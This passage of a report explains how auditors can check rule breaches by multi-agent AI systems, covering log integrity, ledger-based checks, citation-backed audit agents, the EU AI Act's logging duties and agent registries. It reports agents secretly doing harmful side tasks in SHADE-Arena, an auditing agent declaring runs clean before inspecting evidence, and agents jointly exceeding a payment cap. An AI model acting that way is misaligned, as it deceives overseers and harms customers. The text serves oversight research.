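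An undecidable verdict neither clears the reviewer nor justifies blaming it. A company can therefore protect its agents by recording less, an incentive that Blackstone consistency also creates. The simplest remedy is a norm that requires the company to record the reviewer's decisions, so that the auditor can report a missing record as a breach by the company.

### What the measurements support

Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of measurements, all made with tools that they built themselves.

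A program scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and reported 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. About 64 percent involved tools that accept unchecked input from the language model. This is some evidence that public projects lack protections that a trustworthy record depends on, but the scan didn't measure what the projects log. The count may include false alarms, since only 134 findings were in the highest confidence tier. When the researchers scanned the AI assistant OpenClaw with a later version of the program, automatic sorting classified 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives.

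The second set concerns a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record of it. The program added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call across 1,000 calls, while a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. This is good evidence that the added delay doesn't justify failing to keep records. The program recorded which agent made each call, but not the full chain of agents and people behind it.

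The recovery experiments deal with missing logs. The method puts a hidden statistical signal into the text each agent generates, which an auditor with the key can later use to work out who wrote each passage. With four to six agents, it attributed between 82 and 87 percent of tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. In a harder test, with every agent identifier removed, it identified the right agent 22 to 24 percent of the time, compared with at most 4 percent for other methods. An auditor can therefore recover some information about authorship from the text alone, if the operator built in the signal beforehand. This doesn't establish that an auditor can check rules the same way, because a reviewer can let a file through without writing anything in it, and the signal wouldn't reveal that decision.

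Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not combined these tools into a complete audit of one deployed system.

### Checking new rules against old runs

An auditor may want to check a rule that nobody had thought of when the agents ran, but rereading every stored trace for each new rule is expensive. In *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads each trace once and writes a *ledger*, a short factual account of what happened, without being given the rules to be checked later. In a separate call, a model then checks each rule against the ledger alone and gives the run a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

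They tested this on 900 recorded runs, 300 from each of three benchmarks, and measured accuracy by AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen run with a rule violation gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen run without one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect checker scores 1.

A smaller model reading ledgers did better on average than a larger model reading the full traces on four rules that combine several facts, such as a ban on emailing anyone whose address the user had not mentioned. On 300 runs from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which some agents secretly carry out a harmful side task, the smaller model (12 billion parameters) had an average AUC of 0.777, and the larger one (31 billion) had 0.713. Most of the difference came from the rule about unmentioned recipients, where the smaller model scored 0.840 and the larger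 one 0.630. The larger model did slightly better on two of the four rules.

A score of 0.777 is useful for choosing which runs to read, but not for blaming anyone. With the threshold set to flag at most one in ten compliant runs, the ledger method caught 60 percent of the violations of these rules. If 50 of 1,000 runs broke a rule, the auditor would catch about 30 and could wrongly flag up to 95 others, in which case only about a quarter of the flagged runs would contain a violation.

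The ledgers also left out some of what an auditor of the leak would need. In one benchmark, both the user and the agent could act through tools, and the ledgers often didn't record who had done what, which an auditor must know to apply an agent norm. Two rules about private information and unrequested actions depended on what messages said. On those rules, the ledger method's AUC was 0.127 lower than that of the same model reading the full traces. Whether a file is redacted also depends on its contents.

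Better logs can make the model unnecessary for simple rules. In a benchmark whose logs included the inputs to each tool call, a script that only listed the calls and their details had an AUC of 0.963 on rules about single actions, compared with 0.938 for the ledgers. On rules that combined facts, the script scored 0.496, no better than guessing.

Nagarajan and colleagues recommend keeping the original traces and having a person read them before any decision with serious consequences. A new rule is more useful for deciding what to repair than whom to blame, since the agents' vendors had no notice of it.

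### Findings that cite their evidence

An auditor can check an automated finding more easily if it cites specific steps in the trace. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built an auditing agent that has to support every finding with a recorded step and an exact quotation. They gave it 100 traces from an outside collection of multi-agent runs, made with seven software frameworks. It reported one problem in each of 29 traces and none in the other 71. A program confirmed that all 95 pieces of cited evidence matched the traces.

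This validated the citations but not the findings, because an accurate quotation may not prove a breach. Ma and colleagues did not compare the findings with known answers, so the study doesn't show how many of the 29 problems were real or how many others the agent missed.

They did use known answers in an earlier test on 100 of their own traces. The agent reported a problem in all 44 traces that contained the failure they were looking for, and in 33 of the other 56. Some of those 33 contained failures of another kind, so they were not all false alarms. When the same model got a short prompt without the citation rules, it still flagged at least 43 of the 44, but a program could match the citations for only 42 of its 87 findings. The rules therefore made findings much easier to check and barely changed how many of the known failures the model found.

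A report of no problems also needs checking. When run on a different model, the auditing agent reported no problem in 72 of the 100 traces. Its record showed that it had asked to inspect the evidence but declared runs clean before the results arrived.

Each of the 100 outside traces also had at least one step with no named recipient, and the researchers' software left the recipient unknown instead of guessing. If the company's log had the same gap, an auditor might be unable to show that the redactor's file reached the reviewer.

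An auditor who gets no records can still question the agents. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to pose as a customer of a flight-booking agent and provoke it into breaking its rules. In 50 test conversations, the best version provoked violations of 60 percent of the 20 rules, compared with 35 percent for a larger model without the training. The trained model saw only the conversation, but the programs that confirmed the violations read the full trace, including tool calls. An outside auditor can therefore provoke a breach but may need the operator's records to prove it, and that breach would be in a new conversation, not in the run under audit.

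### Duties that a program can't check

Fixed programs can check rules such as "tool X requires prior approval", but many important duties are less definite. Nian and colleagues limit their method to rules that a machine can check. They say it cannot check, for example, a rule that an agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer, which is almost exactly the specification in "two fragments". A duty of reasonable care is even harder to check because it covers situations that nobody foresaw.

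The company could replace part of an open-ended duty with a definite rule forbidding any release that would bring the number of customers who match everything a recipient has received below 20. A program could check this from a record of all the releases. The rule wouldn't cover identification with the help of a photograph from elsewhere, so the company would still need the broader duty.

When a program can't check a rule, the auditor has to judge from the record whether it was broken. Mishra and colleagues could check 16 of their 20 rules with fixed programs and at first used a language model for the other four. One of the four required explicit confirmation before a booking, and checking it can mean deciding whether "sounds good" counts as confirmation. Courts routinely make much harder judgements about reasonable care. An auditor can make such judgements too, but should report them separately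 from the mechanical findings and give reasons, since another auditor might disagree.

### Norms written by the operator

An auditor would judge the company's agents by norms the company itself wrote, and vague norms would protect those agents as much as narrow ones would. If the norm required the reviewer to block unredacted files "where practical", almost nothing the reviewer did would clearly breach it.

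Measurements of breaches also depend on how a breach is defined. OpenClaw's developers exclude several kinds of security finding from their definition of a vulnerability, and Nian and colleagues note that what counts as a violation depends on which policies a deployer chooses to enforce.

The auditor can judge the company's norms against duties that the company can't rewrite alone, such as those in data protection law, vendor contracts and industry standards. The auditor should also check the system norms. In a simulation by Ma and colleagues, customer service agents jointly exceeded a shared cap on compensation in 47 of 60 runs, although each agent's payments could stay within its own limit. The auditor could establish that breach by adding up the recorded payments, without asking whether any agent had misbehaved.

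The operator might also change the norms after an incident. To prevent this, it could give each vendor a dated copy of the norms for that vendor's agent and log which version was in force. The auditor would then have a copy that the operator doesn't control. This wouldn't strengthen weak norms, but vendors would still have advance notice of the rules.

### Records kept by the company under audit

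A company that expects an unfavourable finding has a motive to alter its log. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection:

| Level | Protection | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with access can change entries unnoticed |
| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries |
| 2 | Hash-chained | A change to one entry breaks the links after it |
| 3 | Signed | An outsider can verify the record without relying on the original system |

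A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, which changes if the data change. In a hash chain, the fingerprint $h_i$ of each entry $e_i$ also depends on the previous fingerprint:

$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

If the company changed the reviewer's entry from "passed" to "blocked", that entry's fingerprint would change, and so would every later one. But a company that controls the whole log could recalculate them all and, if it also holds the signing key, sign the new version. It therefore needs to deposit the latest fingerprint regularly with someone outside, such as the auditor. If it then rewrote an earlier entry, the recalculated fingerprint would no longer match the one on deposit. Signing the log after the leak would be too late, because the company could already have changed the entries.

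Even if the log is perfectly protected, the company could have recorded "blocked" at the time for a file that the reviewer let through, or left the event out. An auditor should therefore compare the log with records that the company doesn't control. The recipient has the leaked file and the email that delivered it, and the reviewer's vendor may have its own log. Comparing these records can be difficult, and Nian and colleagues consider it an open problem how several parties, each with only part of the trace, can reach a joint verdict.

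Detailed logs also conflict with the principle in data protection law that organisations should keep no more personal data than they need. A log containing every customer file would be another place for the files to leak from. Fingerprints partly solve this problem too. If the reviewer logs the fingerprint of each file it receives, the auditor can compare those fingerprints with that of the copy that reached the recipient. A match would show that the reviewer received exactly that unredacted file, and the log would contain none of the customer's data. This works only if no agent changed the file afterwards, since even a new header would change the fingerprint.

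### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require some operators to have logs, but these may not be the ones an auditor of the leak would want. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and monitoring its operation.

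Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. For other systems, the amount of detail in the logs must suit the intended purpose. An auditor could argue that a reviewer's blocking decisions are relevant to identifying risks, but the article doesn't mention them. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues more broadly that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply in high-risk work shared by people and AI, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and lapses in oversight.

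These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. Under the amended *Article 113*, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among these uses. An annotated edition of *Article 12* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products subject to other EU safety laws. Sending files to outside recipients is not in itself a listed use, so the company's four agents would probably fall outside these rules even then.

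Article 12 doesn't give anyone a right to see the logs. Under Article 21 of the Act as adopted in 2024, a provider must give the logs under its control to a competent authority that makes a reasoned request for access. An auditor working for a customer or a vendor would instead need a contract or a court order. The auditor would also need to act quickly. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, one company's guide to its duties under the Act, puts the minimum retention period for organisations that use high-risk systems at six months. A customer who discovered a leak after seven months might find that the company had lawfully deleted the logs.

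### From an agent to the party that answers for it

A finding that the reviewer was in breach has no legal effect until someone connects the reviewer to a person or company. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan et al., 2026) divides this connection into two links, one from the action to the agent and one from the agent to its *principal*, the person or organisation it acts for. The paper argues that monitoring agents, rating their reputations and restricting what they can do are useful, but that none of these gives an injured party someone to sue.

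For the first link, each agent signs its actions with its own cryptographic key. The operator can require a signature for each session, call or message. In the leak, a session signature would show only that the reviewer was connected that day, whereas a signature on each call could show that the reviewer made the decision about this file. More frequent signatures provide better evidence but make it easier to track everything an agent does.

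The second link requires a register. He et al. describe a national system they helped build in China, which was due to launch in the third quarter of 2026. The Ministry of Public Security knows each principal's verified identity but not which agents belong to that principal. The State Information Center knows which pseudonym each agent belongs to but not whose pseudonym it is. Businesses that deal with an agent know neither theSIC's pseudonym link nor the principal's identity. To identify the principal, a legal authority needs information from both agencies.

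This protects small operators from having to reveal their identity to every platform they use. The protection relies on institutions rather than mathematics, so a state that can compel both agencies can identify anyone. He and colleagues acknowledge this. They wrote before the system launched, so they had no data on how it works in practice. A private auditor, like any other business, could prove that a particular agent broke a rule but would need a legal authority to find out whose agent it was.

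In the running example, the customer already knows which company held the record and can complain to it directly. A register would matter more if the reviewer belonged to an unknown outside firm. Even then, the registered principal may be a front for someone else, as He and colleagues warn.

The register also doesn't show why the reviewer failed. The company should answer for the failure if it never told the reviewer to block unredacted files, but the vendor that supplied the reviewer may have to answer if the reviewer ignored a clear instruction. To tell these cases apart, the auditor needs the supply contract and a dated history of the reviewer's instructions.
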